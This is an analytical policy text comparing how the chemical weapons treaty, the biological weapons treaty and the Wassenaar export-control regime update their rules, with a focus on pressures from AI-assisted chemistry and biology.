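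In October 2018 Canada, the Netherlands and the United States jointly proposed adding two families of these chemicals to Schedule 1. Russia then made its own proposal, which named further groups. The Council recommended the joint proposal in January 2019, but in February it did not back Russia's. The joint proposal drew an objection within the 90 days, so it went to the Conference. Russia meanwhile narrowed its proposal, and on 27 November 2019 the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus. The changes, the first ever made to the schedules, entered into force on 7 June 2020.

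The listing took about 20 months from the first proposal and 27 months from the poisoning. That is quick for a treaty with 193 parties, particularly as two of the governments involved were accusing each other over the crime that had prompted the change. The joint proposal could have been in force by October 2019 if nobody had objected to the Council's recommendation that January, so the objection delayed it by about eight months. Russia probably found it easier to join the consensus because its own list was also adopted and because the other states might have outvoted it. However, the procedure starts only when a government makes a proposal, and for a quarter of a century none did.

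The new entries soon proved incomplete. In August 2020, two months after they took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. The OPCW found that the agent resembled chemicals in the new entries but was not on any schedule. This did not affect whether the attack was illegal. Jakob reports in *Chemical arms control and disarmament* that many states at the OPCW affirmed in 2021 that the poisoning was a use of chemical weapons, and that 55 parties eventually supported a joint statement saying so. Russia denied responsibility and did not accept that anyone had used a Novichok on its territory.

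### An interpretation adopted by vote

The lists cannot settle disputes about what the ban itself means. One such dispute was over whether police or soldiers may subdue people by spreading chemicals through the air that act on the central nervous system, such as strong anaesthetics. In the best-known case, the Moscow theatre siege of October 2002, Russian forces pumped such an agent into the building and more than 120 hostages died. Some states thought this kind of use might be lawful because Article II lists law enforcement as a permitted purpose.

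Switzerland officially raised the question at the convention's second review conference in 2008, and Australia and the United States later supported it. The argument was about whether these agents could be of a type "consistent" with law enforcement. In 2018 the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board reported that they are not riot control agents, which cause brief irritation. It also reported that they can have a very low safety margin when dispersed in the air, because the dose is uneven and people respond differently. The Executive Council recommended a decision in March 2021, and the Conference took it up in December.

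In the resulting text, the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), the Conference decided that spreading such chemicals through the air "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes", but did not change their other permitted uses. Because the understanding depends on current science, the Conference also asked that the advisory board keep reviewing the subject and report at least at every future review conference. The parties can then return to the question if the evidence changes.

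The Conference could not reach consensus, and Switzerland asked for a roll-call vote. Eighty-five states voted in favour, 10 voted against and 33 abstained, according to the official record of the session (OPCW 2021). Those against included China, Iran and Russia, and those abstaining included India, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. Abstentions do not count towards the two-thirds majority, so the decision passed with 89 per cent. If they had counted, it would have narrowly failed, with 66.4 per cent. The 85 supporters were less than half of the convention's members.

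Most of the states that voted against the decision argued that it had no basis in the convention and amounted to an amendment that illegally bypassed Article XV, as Jakob recounts. Iran and Russia formally dissociated themselves from it. Some of the states that abstained did not object to the substance but disliked the process or the OPCW's growing habit of voting. At the same session, members also had to vote on the budget and the annual report. Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, complained that the decision did not name the chemicals it covered, and that about 10,000 such substances had uses in farming, medicine and other fields, according to the Russian state news agency TASS.

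Shulgin's complaint is weak, because the decision covers only aerosols for law enforcement and leaves farmers and drug companies unaffected. The argument about amendment is stronger, since Article II had seemed to leave the question open and the decision closed it. On balance, the supporters have the better reading, because Article II already required the type of chemical to fit the purpose, and the scientific advice gave good reason to think that these chemicals did not. Opponents could also have blocked a formal amendment with a single vote, so an interpretation was the only realistic way to settle the matter.

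The decision's legal force is less clear. It is not a subsequent agreement of all the parties, since ten of them voted against it. But the convention lets the Conference take decisions on any matter related to the treaty, so a court could give the vote some weight as practice of the organisation. Nothing in the convention makes the Conference's interpretations binding on members who reject them. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had long campaigned on the issue, welcomed the decision but warned against reading it to mean that other toxic chemicals, or other ways of delivering them, are acceptable as weapons in law enforcement.

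The decision took 13 years from Switzerland's first initiative, about six times as long as the Novichok listing took from the Salisbury attack. Interpretation was much slower here than changing the text of an annex, though it is often thought of as the quick way to update a treaty. States had an agreed timetable for changing the schedules but none for resolving a disagreement about Article II.

### The Scientific Advisory Board

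The convention requires the Conference to review scientific and technological developments that could affect how the treaty works. A Scientific Advisory Board of 25 scientists has helped with this since the late 1990s. Governments nominate the scientists, and the Director-General appoints them for three years and can reappoint them once. They serve in a personal capacity. Parties to the biological weapons treaty have also proposed a science body.

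When the board lacks expertise on a subject, the Director-General can set up a temporary working group of board members and outside specialists. Earlier groups studied the overlap between chemistry and biology, verification methods, techniques for investigating attacks, and biological toxins. A group on education led the OPCW to create a permanent advisory board on that subject, according to *The Scientific Advisory Board* (2024), a history of the board.

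The board advises the Director-General, who writes a response and sends both documents to the member states. The Director-General can often act on advice about the work of the OPCW's staff, the Secretariat, but if the advice concerns what states must do, a government has to turn it into a proposal and find enough support. The finding about aerosols dates from April 2018, but the Council did not recommend a decision until almost three years later. Switzerland and its allies had been arguing for a decision since before the board reported, and without them the finding might have led to nothing.

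The process can be slow even when nobody objects, as the board's advice on AI shows. In 2012 the board noted the growth of shared chemical databases, and in 2018 it advised the OPCW to keep assessing AI and related fields. It held a workshop on AI in chemistry in June 2022, and in 2023 it recommended monitoring the risks and opportunities closely. The Director-General announced a working group in July 2024, and the group began its one-year mandate in January 2025. By then, models that help chemists plan how to make a compound were already in commercial use.

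### What the board's AI group found

The working group had 15 members from 14 countries, including board members, academics and people from the technology and chemical industries. It met in The Hague and Shanghai and heard 26 presentations. The European Union and the United States paid for its work and China hosted a meeting, so the group had support from governments on both sides of the 2021 vote. The OPCW published the group's report, *Artificial Intelligence*, in March 2026.

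The group found that AI is already changing the parts of chemistry that matter most to the convention. AI tools can predict a compound's properties and suggest ways to make it. They could help the OPCW anticipate threats that "may not be explicitly captured by existing schedules", but they could also reduce the time and expertise needed to design a toxic chemical. The group paid particular attention to automated laboratories that people can operate remotely. As these spread, chemical work will depend less on skilled people in a known place, and the traditional signs of a weapons programme may change.

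Its 16 recommendations fall into five areas:

| Area | Examples of what the group recommended |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | Keep tracking AI and automated laboratories, including through regular assessments and work with developers |
| Outreach | Keep a list of companies that sell AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, warn them about the risks, and draw up signs of misuse that national authorities can recognise |
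| Verification | Build an AI system, with human experts checking its output, to process the declarations that states submit, and test whether AI can help find anomalies and identify chemicals |
| Readiness and training | Hire data scientists and software engineers, train inspectors with simulations, and use AI to study possible future threats |
| Capacity building | Help governments recognise misuse, and pair states that are advanced in AI with states that are not |

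These are sensible steps, and most are within the Secretariat's power. None of the 16 asks the parties to change a schedule or adopt an interpretation of the convention, partly because of the group's role. *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, Hotchkiss and Mousannif's presentation of the report, describes the assessment as purely scientific and technical, and leaves political considerations to the Director-General and the parties. The group also concluded that no single assessment could be enough, because the field is moving too fast. That is a good argument for monitoring AI continuously, but the OPCW will need money and staff to do it.

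At first, the OPCW mainly discussed the report. The Director-General told the Executive Council on 10 March 2026 that the report was already on the organisation's website, but that the Scientific Advisory Board had yet to adopt it formally and his own endorsement would follow (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026). At the same session, the Secretariat briefed the Council on the group's work and 18 delegations made statements, but the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) records no decision on the subject. Attas (2026), in *Statement of the European Union*, welcomed the findings, called for experts to monitor AI continuously, and offered further voluntary funding. The UK government also welcomed the board's recommendations on emerging technologies in its *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the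 OPCW*.

### Chemicals that nobody has listed

AI puts pressure on the weakest point of this design, its speed. The parties take about a year to add an entry to a list, even when they agree, whereas software can propose large numbers of new compounds very quickly. *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI*, an opinion article in Modern Diplomacy, goes further and argues that AI makes possible new lethal chemicals "beyond the scope of the CWC".

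Legally, the treaty's general purpose criterion covers any toxic chemical that someone means to use as a weapon, whether a person or a program designed it, and no matter when. In February 2026, five European governments announced that Navalny, who had died in a Russian prison two years earlier, had been killed with epibatidine, a frog toxin that chemists can also make. Epibatidine is not on the schedules, but the treaty covered it without an amendment. According to the OPCW statement, the Director-General replied to the governments that any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity is use of a chemical weapon, whatever the chemical's origin.

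An entry can also cover a whole family of related compounds, as the Novichok entries do, including many that nobody has yet made. If drafters define the family too narrowly, a close relative may fall outside it, as happened with the agent used on Navalny in 2020, but a wide definition may impose declarations and inspections on companies that make harmless products. AI could help the parties choose better definitions, though the public would still learn from every new entry which chemicals governments are worried about.

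The broad ban therefore answers the legal objection, but routine inspection still depends mostly on the schedules. States must also declare plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, generally above a threshold of 200 tonnes a year, and the OPCW can inspect some of them. The negotiators were thinking of factories that a state could convert to make weapons for an army. A few grams of poison would be useless on a battlefield but could be enough for a murder. A small laboratory making that much of an unlisted poison is far below the threshold, so it has nothing to declare and is not routinely inspected.

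Inspectors see even less of design work. Someone who uses a model to design a chemical weapon may well be violating Article I, which bans development as well as production. But states do not declare software, data or models under the convention, and the OPCW has no routine right to examine them. A company that sells a tool for planning synthesis usually does not know what a customer intends. The working group's proposals to list such companies and speak to them would help the OPCW understand the industry, but would not oblige the companies to do anything.

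The remaining safeguards for unlisted chemicals are national law, investigation after an attack, and the challenge inspection, which can cover any site in a member state. Each party must make sure that people under its jurisdiction use toxic chemicals only for permitted purposes. This duty is probably the most useful protection against private criminals, but how well it works varies with each country's police and regulators, and it does little against a government that is itself the offender. No party asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. After an attack, investigators can establish what happened, but they cannot force the suspected state to cooperate. When the five governments asked Russia to explain the epibatidine finding, the Council passed on the request, heard statements from both sides and kept the matter on its agenda.

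The parties could try to narrow the gap by changing which sites they inspect instead of adding more chemicals. The thresholds for declaring plants are in the verification annex, which the simplified procedure can change if the matter is only administrative or technical. Lowering a threshold slightly might qualify. Extending inspection to small laboratories, or to the computers on which chemists design compounds, would place a large new burden on states and companies, and a government that opposed it could argue that the change was not technical. The Conference would have to decide that question, by a two-thirds vote if necessary. If it agreed with the objection, the proposal would need an ordinary amendment, which any party could block by voting against it.

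## Periodic review by all parties, as in the biological weapons treaty

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972, two decades before the chemical weapons treaty. Its parties hold a review conference about every five years, go through the treaty article by article, and record in a final declaration how they interpret it. Unlike the chemical weapons treaty, the BWC has no lists to amend, no inspectors and no organisation.

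Supporters value this method because every party can take part in the restatement and no parliament has to ratify it. The method's best-known defender is the British scholar Nicholas Sims, who has written about the treaty since the 1980s. In *New Hope after the Sixth Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2007), he describes the treaty as advancing by "a steady process of internal evolution", in which governments work out what the existing articles imply. He argues that the parties would not need amendments or new binding obligations as long as this process kept up confidence in the treaty.

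The failure of formal lawmaking gives this view some support. From 1995 to 2001 the parties tried to write a protocol with binding measures to strengthen compliance, but the talks broke down so badly that the negotiators could not even agree on a procedural report. The parties have also never amended the treaty. An amendment would take effect once a majority of them had accepted it, but only for those parties.

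### The ban and the duty to review it

Under Article I, the parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs, other biological agents or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", if the type or quantity has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". "Prophylactic" means preventing disease, for example by making vaccines. The article also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver these agents. Article I is an earlier version of the general purpose criterion in the chemical weapons treaty.

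The ban has not gone out of date because Article I covers biological agents and toxins whatever their origin or method of production. In 1972, nobody could make a virus from chemical ingredients. When scientists first did so in 2002, with poliovirus, Article I already covered the result.

Article XII required a single review conference, five years after the treaty entered into force in 1975. The conference had to check whether the parties were fulfilling the treaty's purposes, taking into account "any new scientific and technological developments". The parties chose to hold every later conference, and in 2011 they agreed to hold one at least every five years.

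### How the understandings build up

Diplomats call the statements in these declarations "additional understandings and agreements". *Preparing for Success at the Ninth Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Review Conference* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2021) quotes a conference document that defines them as statements that either interpret a provision or give guidance on how to carry it out. Each conference can repeat, reword or add to what earlier ones agreed, and the secretariat compiles the results article by article.

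The most important understanding is about the use of biological weapons, which Article I doesn't mention, although it bans having them. The drafters left use to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans it in war, but many states had joined the protocol while reserving a right to retaliate in kind. In 1996 Iran proposed adding the word "use" to Article I and the treaty's title. The conference instead declared that any use without a peaceful purpose is "effectively a violation of Article I". The reasoning is sound, because a state can't use a weapon it has never acquired or kept. All the parties at the meeting closed the gap together, whereas Iran's amendment would have bound states one at a time.

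A 1986 understanding, proposed by Finland, widened the ban on transferring biological weapons. Under this interpretation, Article III covers any recipient "at the international, national, or sub-national levels", including terrorist groups.

The parties have found new methods in biology harder to describe. Their 1996 declaration listed the sciences that worried them most, including molecular biology, genetic engineering and genome studies. Before the 2006 conference, some parties wanted a longer list, and the Netherlands argued for mentioning nanotechnology specifically. But readers might have taken a longer list as complete, so the parties dropped the list and declared that the ban covers every relevant advance, in the life sciences or any other field.

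In the same declaration they stated that the treaty covers "all naturally or artificially created or altered" agents and toxins, and their components. Sims explains that someone had reordered the clauses in 1991, probably by mistake, which left some doubt for 15 years about whether the words on artificial agents applied to microbes as well as toxins. The new statement removed that doubt. Restating an understanding therefore carries some risk, since each new version could weaken the old one.

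### What the understandings are worth in law

Sims calls the results "politically binding", meaning that governments owe it to each other to respect them but have taken on no new legal duty. This seems right for many understandings. Since 1986, for example, the parties have promised to exchange information every year on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. No article of the treaty requires these confidence-building measures, and in 2006 only about a third of the parties were reporting.

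The understandings that interpret the treaty carry more weight than the label "politically binding" suggests. The statements on use and on artificial agents both seem to qualify as subsequent agreements. They also have wider support than the chemical treaty's 2021 decision on aerosols, which ten states voted against. However, the biological weapons treaty has no provision for sending disputes to a court, so the understandings matter mostly in arguments between governments.

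The status of an understanding is less clear if a later conference does not repeat it. In 2006 the president of the conference proposed a line recognising the lasting value of all earlier declarations. The United States rejected this because the 1996 declaration had said that effective verification could reinforce the treaty. The parties then reaffirmed the most important understandings one by one and left out those on verification. An understanding does not lapse just because a later text omits it, but a government that dislikes it can cite the omission against it.

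### When the conference cannot agree

The parties take these decisions by consensus, and the results have been uneven.

| Conference | What the parties agreed |
|---|---|
| 1980 | A final declaration, which began the practice of recording understandings |
| 1986 | A final declaration and the first confidence-building measures |
| 1991 | A final declaration, more of these measures, and an expert study of verification |
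| 1996 | A final declaration, including the understanding on use |
| 2001–2002 | No final declaration, only a programme of annual meetings |
| 2006 | A final declaration and a small support unit |
| 2011 | A final declaration and a commitment to review the treaty at least every five years |
| 2016 | A final declaration, but no programme of work for the years that followed |
| 2022 | No article-by-article review, but a working group to strengthen the treaty |

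The 2001 conference came a few months after the protocol talks collapsed. On its last day the United States tried to abolish the group that had negotiated the protocol, and the parties suspended the meeting for almost a year to avoid ending in open failure. When they returned, they accepted a rescue plan that the conference president had presented as non-negotiable. In 2016 the parties could agree only to keep meeting annually, and they put off deciding what to discuss until the next year's meeting.

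The parties' failure to review the articles in 2022 matters more for keeping the treaty current. Their latest joint statement on what Article I covers still dates from 2016, before language models could help anyone with laboratory work. The parties are supposed to restate the treaty every five years, but by their next opportunity, the conference due in 2027, they will have gone 11 years without doing so.

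The parties also have very little help between conferences. The Implementation Support Unit, which they created in 2006, began with three staff, and the 2022 conference added a fourth position only until 2027. The OPCW has about 500 staff. The unit's mandate also needs periodic renewal, and Revill and colleagues point out that the unit would cease to exist if the parties failed to agree on it. Unlike in most treaties, a state that withholds consensus can therefore stop existing work as well as new work.

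These limits have most weakened the review of new scientific developments. Article XII requires the parties to consider such developments, but Revill and colleagues found that no review conference had ever examined them systematically and in depth. In 2006 the parties considered assessing them more regularly between conferences, but dropped the idea in the final bargaining, along with a wider list of standing topics.

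### Designing a scientific body

The 2022 conference tried to fix this in guarded terms, deciding "to develop with a view to establishing" a mechanism that would review relevant science and advise the parties. It set up a Working Group, open to all parties, to recommend how to do this. The group could meet for 15 days a year from 2023 to 2026 and had to work by consensus. It also had to cover verification, national laws, help for states under attack and several other subjects. In addition, it had to design a second mechanism, for international cooperation in peaceful uses of biology. Many developing countries care most about cooperation, so delegations have treated the two mechanisms as a pair.

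The conference urged the group to finish by the end of 2025. The group met for two weeks in December 2024 but did not agree on recommendations, and the talks continued in 2025.

A central choice was between a small panel of selected scientists, like the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, and a body open to every party. The International Science Council's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) argued for "recognized experts" in an "independent subsidiary body". Such a panel can work quickly and is harder for governments to steer. An open body gives a voice to countries that might never win a seat on a panel, and governments find it harder to dismiss findings that their own expert helped write. But with more than 180 parties, an open body could easily turn into another negotiation.

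The chair's draft of October 2025, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), combined the two.

| Body | Members | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Review Group | One expert from each party that nominates one | Write a broad annual review of the assigned topics |
| Reporting Committee | 25 experts whom the review conference appoints | Use that review to write an annual report with findings and recommendations |
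| Temporary working groups | At most 15 experts, including outsiders | Study one narrow issue in depth |

The experts would serve in a personal capacity and meet in private. Their reports would need consensus but could include minority views. This is a sensible compromise. At a meeting the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) held in August 2026, speakers from other scientific bodies said that recording dissent openly is often more useful than hiding it (UNIDIR, 2026).

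The draft's rules on who sets the questions were more restrictive. A review conference or special conference would choose broad themes by consensus, and the annual meeting of the parties could assign specific topics within them. Experts could also propose topics. A temporary group could start only after a written procedure in which any party could object, whereas the OPCW's Director-General can set one up alone. A single government could therefore keep an awkward theme off the list for five years, or block a temporary group from studying a sudden advance.

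### The negotiations of 2026

The parties had agreed on about half of the draft by the end of their December 2025 session, according to CBW Events, for which the analyst Richard Guthrie writes daily reports from the meetings. They added a session in February 2026 to keep up the pace.

CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records useful progress in February on the smaller questions. The Reporting Committee would have "up to 25" members, and all parties would share the cost of the members' attendance. A temporary group would normally get 60 days' notice of a meeting but could waive it in urgent cases. By the end of the week, about three-quarters of the whole text had at least informal agreement.

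The larger disputes were about control. Some delegations wanted the annual meeting to be able to create temporary groups and take other decisions, because the next review conference could be years away. Others wanted to reserve these powers for the review conference. The parties also disagreed over whether the mechanism should need renewal at each review conference or continue until one decided to end it. Under consensus, a single state could end the mechanism by blocking its renewal in the first case, or keep it going by blocking its termination in the second.

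Guthrie seldom attributes these positions to particular countries, but in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) he names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, while the great majority broadly supported the draft. At the start of the August session, some delegations declined to confirm paragraphs they had accepted in informal talks. The chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, set aside the role of consensus and the powers of the annual meeting, on which delegations were far apart. The next day he also set aside economic and trade sanctions, which Guthrie thought were probably the hardest subject, so that work on the rest could continue.

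The parties agreed that the Review Group would report to them every year and that each review conference would receive a five-year compilation. They also settled how to choose topics for the Review Group and how to replace members of the Reporting Committee, and they agreed that temporary groups would exist only for a specific time. By the close, the parties had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text.

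That figure overstates how close the parties were. All the agreed paragraphs are provisional until the parties accept the whole report, and the text not yet agreed includes the questions of who controls the mechanism. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the last afternoon, Russia asked for brackets around an entire paragraph on the science mechanism because it saw the paragraph as tied to the principle of consensus. Germany wanted brackets around the words "by consensus". The United States had wanted to delete references to gender balance and fair geographical representation in choosing experts, and Spain, Panama, Uganda, Cuba and Togo each defended one or both.

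The session also raised doubts about how much say each state has in the process. Much of the bargaining took place in parallel small groups, and some delegations had only one person available. Even Australia's delegate said they had been unable to attend every group and were seeing one text for the first time. Diplomats also change posts often. In February, Guthrie estimated that only a handful of those present had taken the training on scientific advice offered before the 2022 conference. Every party has the right to take part in an open meeting, but those with small foreign ministries may still have to accept what better-staffed delegations have worked out.

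The last session within the group's mandate runs from 7 to 11 December 2026 in Geneva, according to UNODA, the UN disarmament office. On the opening day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates by video that the treaty still had no permanent body to assess science and no way to verify compliance, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reported. The parties had not yet agreed on the mechanism when the session opened.

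The Working Group can only recommend creating the scientific body, so even if it agreed that week, a review conference or an earlier special conference would still have to decide. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". At best, the parties will have taken about five years to set up a body to tell them what has changed.

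### Restating the ban and deciding cases

Repeating that the treaty covers everything does help settle whether it applies to new technology. In August 2026, Meyer told the delegates about reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. No government can credibly argue that the treaty excludes such a virus because a program designed it. The treaty's original wording on method already pointed towards including it, and the 2006 statement on artificially created agents removed any doubt. If the treaty had listed specific germs instead, it would have needed an amendment to cover these viruses.

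Serious disputes under this treaty have mostly been about what a state was doing with a germ, and seldom about whether the treaty covers it. In 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk died of anthrax, and the United States suspected an accident at a weapons site. The 1980 review conference set the matter aside until it had agreed on its final declaration. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that military work had caused the outbreak. The final document of the 1996 conference also omitted Iraq's admission that it had broken the treaty, as Revill and colleagues recount. Both omissions helped the parties to agree, and the second kept the protocol talks going. But they also meant that governments reaffirmed the ban in general terms without addressing known or suspected violations.

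The treaty's procedures for such cases have not filled the gap. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories, which both countries denied. The parties held a formal consultation that September and reached no common conclusion. Russia then asked the United Nations Security Council to investigate, but only Russia and China voted in favour, three members voted against and ten abstained. Most governments may well have thought the accusation baseless, but no body could examine the evidence and say so on behalf of the parties.

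The proposed science mechanism would not change this. The 2025 draft gives it only advisory functions and expressly denies it authority over policy. Its experts could explain what a new technique makes possible, which would help governments that lack their own specialists, but they could not rule that a laboratory's stock was too large for vaccine research.

Broad restatements can also leave new borderline questions unanswered. Suppose a company uses AI to design the genetic sequence of a more dangerous virus and stores it as a computer file, but never makes the virus. Article I bans developing biological agents, and the 2006 understanding covers their components, but neither makes clear whether a file counts. The treaty does not mention research. The declaration that Article I applies to all relevant technology suggests that the parties would want the ban to cover the most dangerous cases,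 but it does not help a national regulator decide where harmless design work ends.

A restatement can make the ban look narrower than it is. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) includes threats to materiel (equipment and supplies) among those the treaty must now address. An organism bred to destroy fuel or plastic would be one example. Article I bans hostile biological agents without specifying what they attack. But the 2006 declaration describes agents as covered "whether they affect humans, animals or plants", which might lead a reader to think that agents that attack equipment are not. The phrase was probably meant to stress the treaty's breadth. A future conference could correct it in a sentence, but only if it agreed on a final declaration.

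## Technical experts in a small group of states, as in export controls

Governments mostly update their shared controls on sensitive technology exports without a treaty. In four informal groups, called export control regimes, supplier states agree on lists of goods, software and technical knowledge that companies may export only with a government licence. The Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and drones, the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear items, and the Australia Group covers chemical and biological ones. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use items, which are civilian products with military uses. All four groups decide by consensus, and their rules are politically rather than legally binding, as Brockmann explains in a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Members apply the rules through their national laws.

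Supporters of this method would leave updates to government engineers and licensing officials. These specialists can write a limit precise enough for an exporter to check against a data sheet, and they notice when ordinary products exceed it. No parliament has to ratify the result, so member states can revise a list every year and correct mistakes quickly. After the Wassenaar changes of December 2014, for example, they made three editorial corrections in February and another in March, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2015). Negotiation should also be easier among a few dozen governments with similar licensing systems than among the 193 parties to the chemical weapons treaty.

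### From a proposal to a national law

The Wassenaar Arrangement began work in 1996. It replaced COCOM, a committee through which the United States and 16 allies had restricted sales to communist countries from 1950 to 1994, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Russia, formerly a target of such controls, was a founding member. The 42 members now include the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, South Africa, Türkiye, Ukraine and every EU country except Cyprus. China, Israel and Brazil are not members.

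A member proposes a change to the list in writing, usually early in the year. Technical and licensing specialists from the member governments then work through the proposal in the Experts Group, over several meetings in Vienna. Under the selection criteria published by the Wassenaar Arrangement (2018), a dual-use item should be a major or key element in developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities. The experts also consider whether buyers could get the item from non-members, whether governments could effectively control its export, and whether it can be specified clearly and objectively.

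The sponsor often has to rewrite the proposal to win over other members. If the sponsor succeeds, the text goes to the annual plenary, normally held in December, which can adopt it only by consensus. A successful proposal can therefore be adopted in less than a year. Publication is also quick. In 2025, the plenary ended on 4 December and the new lists were online the next day, according to a newsletter from the University of Liège (2025).

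The published list gains legal force only when a government puts it into national law. The founding document, reprinted in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Guidelines & Procedures, including the Initial Elements* (2011), leaves implementation to "national discretion" and makes each state solely responsible for its own export decisions. If one member refuses a sale, another may still approve it, but must inform the others if the item is among the more sensitive ones. According to a footnote, Russia and Ukraine viewed the dual-use list as only a reference list.

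Some countries' laws refer to the latest version of the list, so changes apply there at once. Israel's law works this way even though Israel is not a member, according to Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement*. Elsewhere, officials must first amend a national schedule, and the delay varies. The United States took six months to adopt the changes of December 2012 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2012 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2013), ten months to adopt those of December 2017 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2018), and 21 months to issue its main rule on those of December 2018 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2018 Plenary Decisions Implementation*, 2020). Avoiding ratification saves time, but companies in different member states may work under different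 lists for a year or more.

### The limit on fast computers

Wassenaar's control on fast computers is the closest precedent for a compute threshold in an AI agreement. It applies to computers above a stated "adjusted peak performance" (APP), a measure that the members adopted in December 2005 to replace one that suited machines with many processors badly. In simple form, the formula is:

APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … + (Wₙ × Rₙ)

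Each pair of terms stands for one processor. R is the largest number of calculations the processor can do per second on high-precision numbers, meaning those stored with at least 64 bits. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. Vector processors are built to work on long rows of numbers at once, and they must meet a technical definition in the list to get the higher weight. The exporter adds up the weighted speeds of the processors that work simultaneously and share memory, and gives the total in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted calculations per second.

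A computer with 1,000 ordinary processors, each doing 16 such calculations per cycle at 2.5 billion cycles a second, can do 40 trillion a second. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 12 WT, which is above the limit that the members agreed in December 2013 but below the one they agreed a year later.

| Wassenaar list | Limit (WT) |
|---|---|
| December 2005 | 0.75 |
| By 2010 | 1.5 |
| By 2012 | 3 |
| December 2013 | 8 |
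| December 2014 | 12.5 |
| December 2015 | 16 |
| December 2017 | 29 |
| By 2022 | 70 |

The limit rose more than ninetyfold over this period, doubling about every two and a half years. Without these increases, governments would soon have been licensing ordinary office servers. This is good evidence that a group of technical experts can keep a limit up to date for a long time, at least when it only has to go up. Each increase freed companies from paperwork, so manufacturers had good reason to support it.

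The formula itself has kept up less well with technology, because it ignores calculations with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which AI developers mostly use to train models. Nvidia's H100, a chip many of them have used since 2022, can do about 1,000 trillion 16-bit calculations per second but at most 67 trillion 64-bit ones. One chip therefore scores about 20 WT, well below the limit of 70. A server with eight of them may exceed the limit, but only because of 64-bit capacity that AI developers hardly need and that a chip designer could leave out. When the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, it wrote a separate rule that also counts less precise calculations.

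Outsiders would find it harder to check a training threshold for AI than a limit based on APP. APP describes the speed of a machine, which an exporter can work out before selling it. A training threshold would count all the calculations that went into a model, perhaps over months and in several data centres, and outsiders would have to rely largely on the developer's records. The threshold might also have to come down as training becomes more efficient. Each reduction would bring more companies under the rule, so the experts could expect much more resistance than they met over computer controls.

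### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the members added controls on surveillance technology, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. One entry covered equipment for monitoring internet traffic. Slides by the Wassenaar Arrangement show that it applied only to equipment that could do all four of the following: work on a network as large as a national backbone, extract and index the content of messages, search by personal details such as a name or phone number, and map a person's contacts.

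The other new controls concerned "intrusion software". The members defined this as software that avoids detection by monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections, and that either takes or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside. The controls covered the systems used to create, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technical knowledge (called "technology") needed to develop it. They did not cover the intrusion software itself, so that a person with an infected laptop would not need an export licence.

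Security researchers objected because they need the same knowledge for defence. To show that a flaw is real, a researcher often writes a small program that exploits it and e-mails the program to the software's maker, who may be in another country. Under a literal reading of the rule, sending that e-mail could require an export licence. Companies that test clients' networks by breaking into them had a similar problem with their tools. The objections grew after the US government proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, and Google and Facebook were among those who opposed it.

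By then the EU had already put the 2013 entries into force. The United States did not finalise its rule, and in March 2016 it accepted that the members needed to renegotiate the text. The plenary of December 2016 left the main problem unsolved. In December 2017 the members exempted knowledge that people share to get a flaw repaired ("vulnerability disclosure") or to deal with an attack ("cyber incident response"). They also narrowed the control on software for operating intrusion tools so that it covered only software for "command and control". The revised US rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

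The correction was sensible, and a treaty conference would be unlikely to rewrite a definition in such detail. But the method also partly caused the mistake. Government experts agreed on the text in confidential meetings, and many of the people who understood its effects had no formal chance to comment until a national consultation 17 months later. Evans (2009) notes in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement* that cooperation on export controls assumes that governments can define what they want to control. A machine with a measurable speed is much easier to define than knowledge that attackers and defenders share.

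### The Russian blockage

Russia has used its veto to stop important additions to the Wassenaar list since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. The members' discussions are confidential, so there is no official record of every proposal that Russia refused. The best evidence is what other members have since controlled on their own, which suggests that the blocked items include quantum computers, the cooling systems and amplifiers they need, and several kinds of equipment for making advanced chips.

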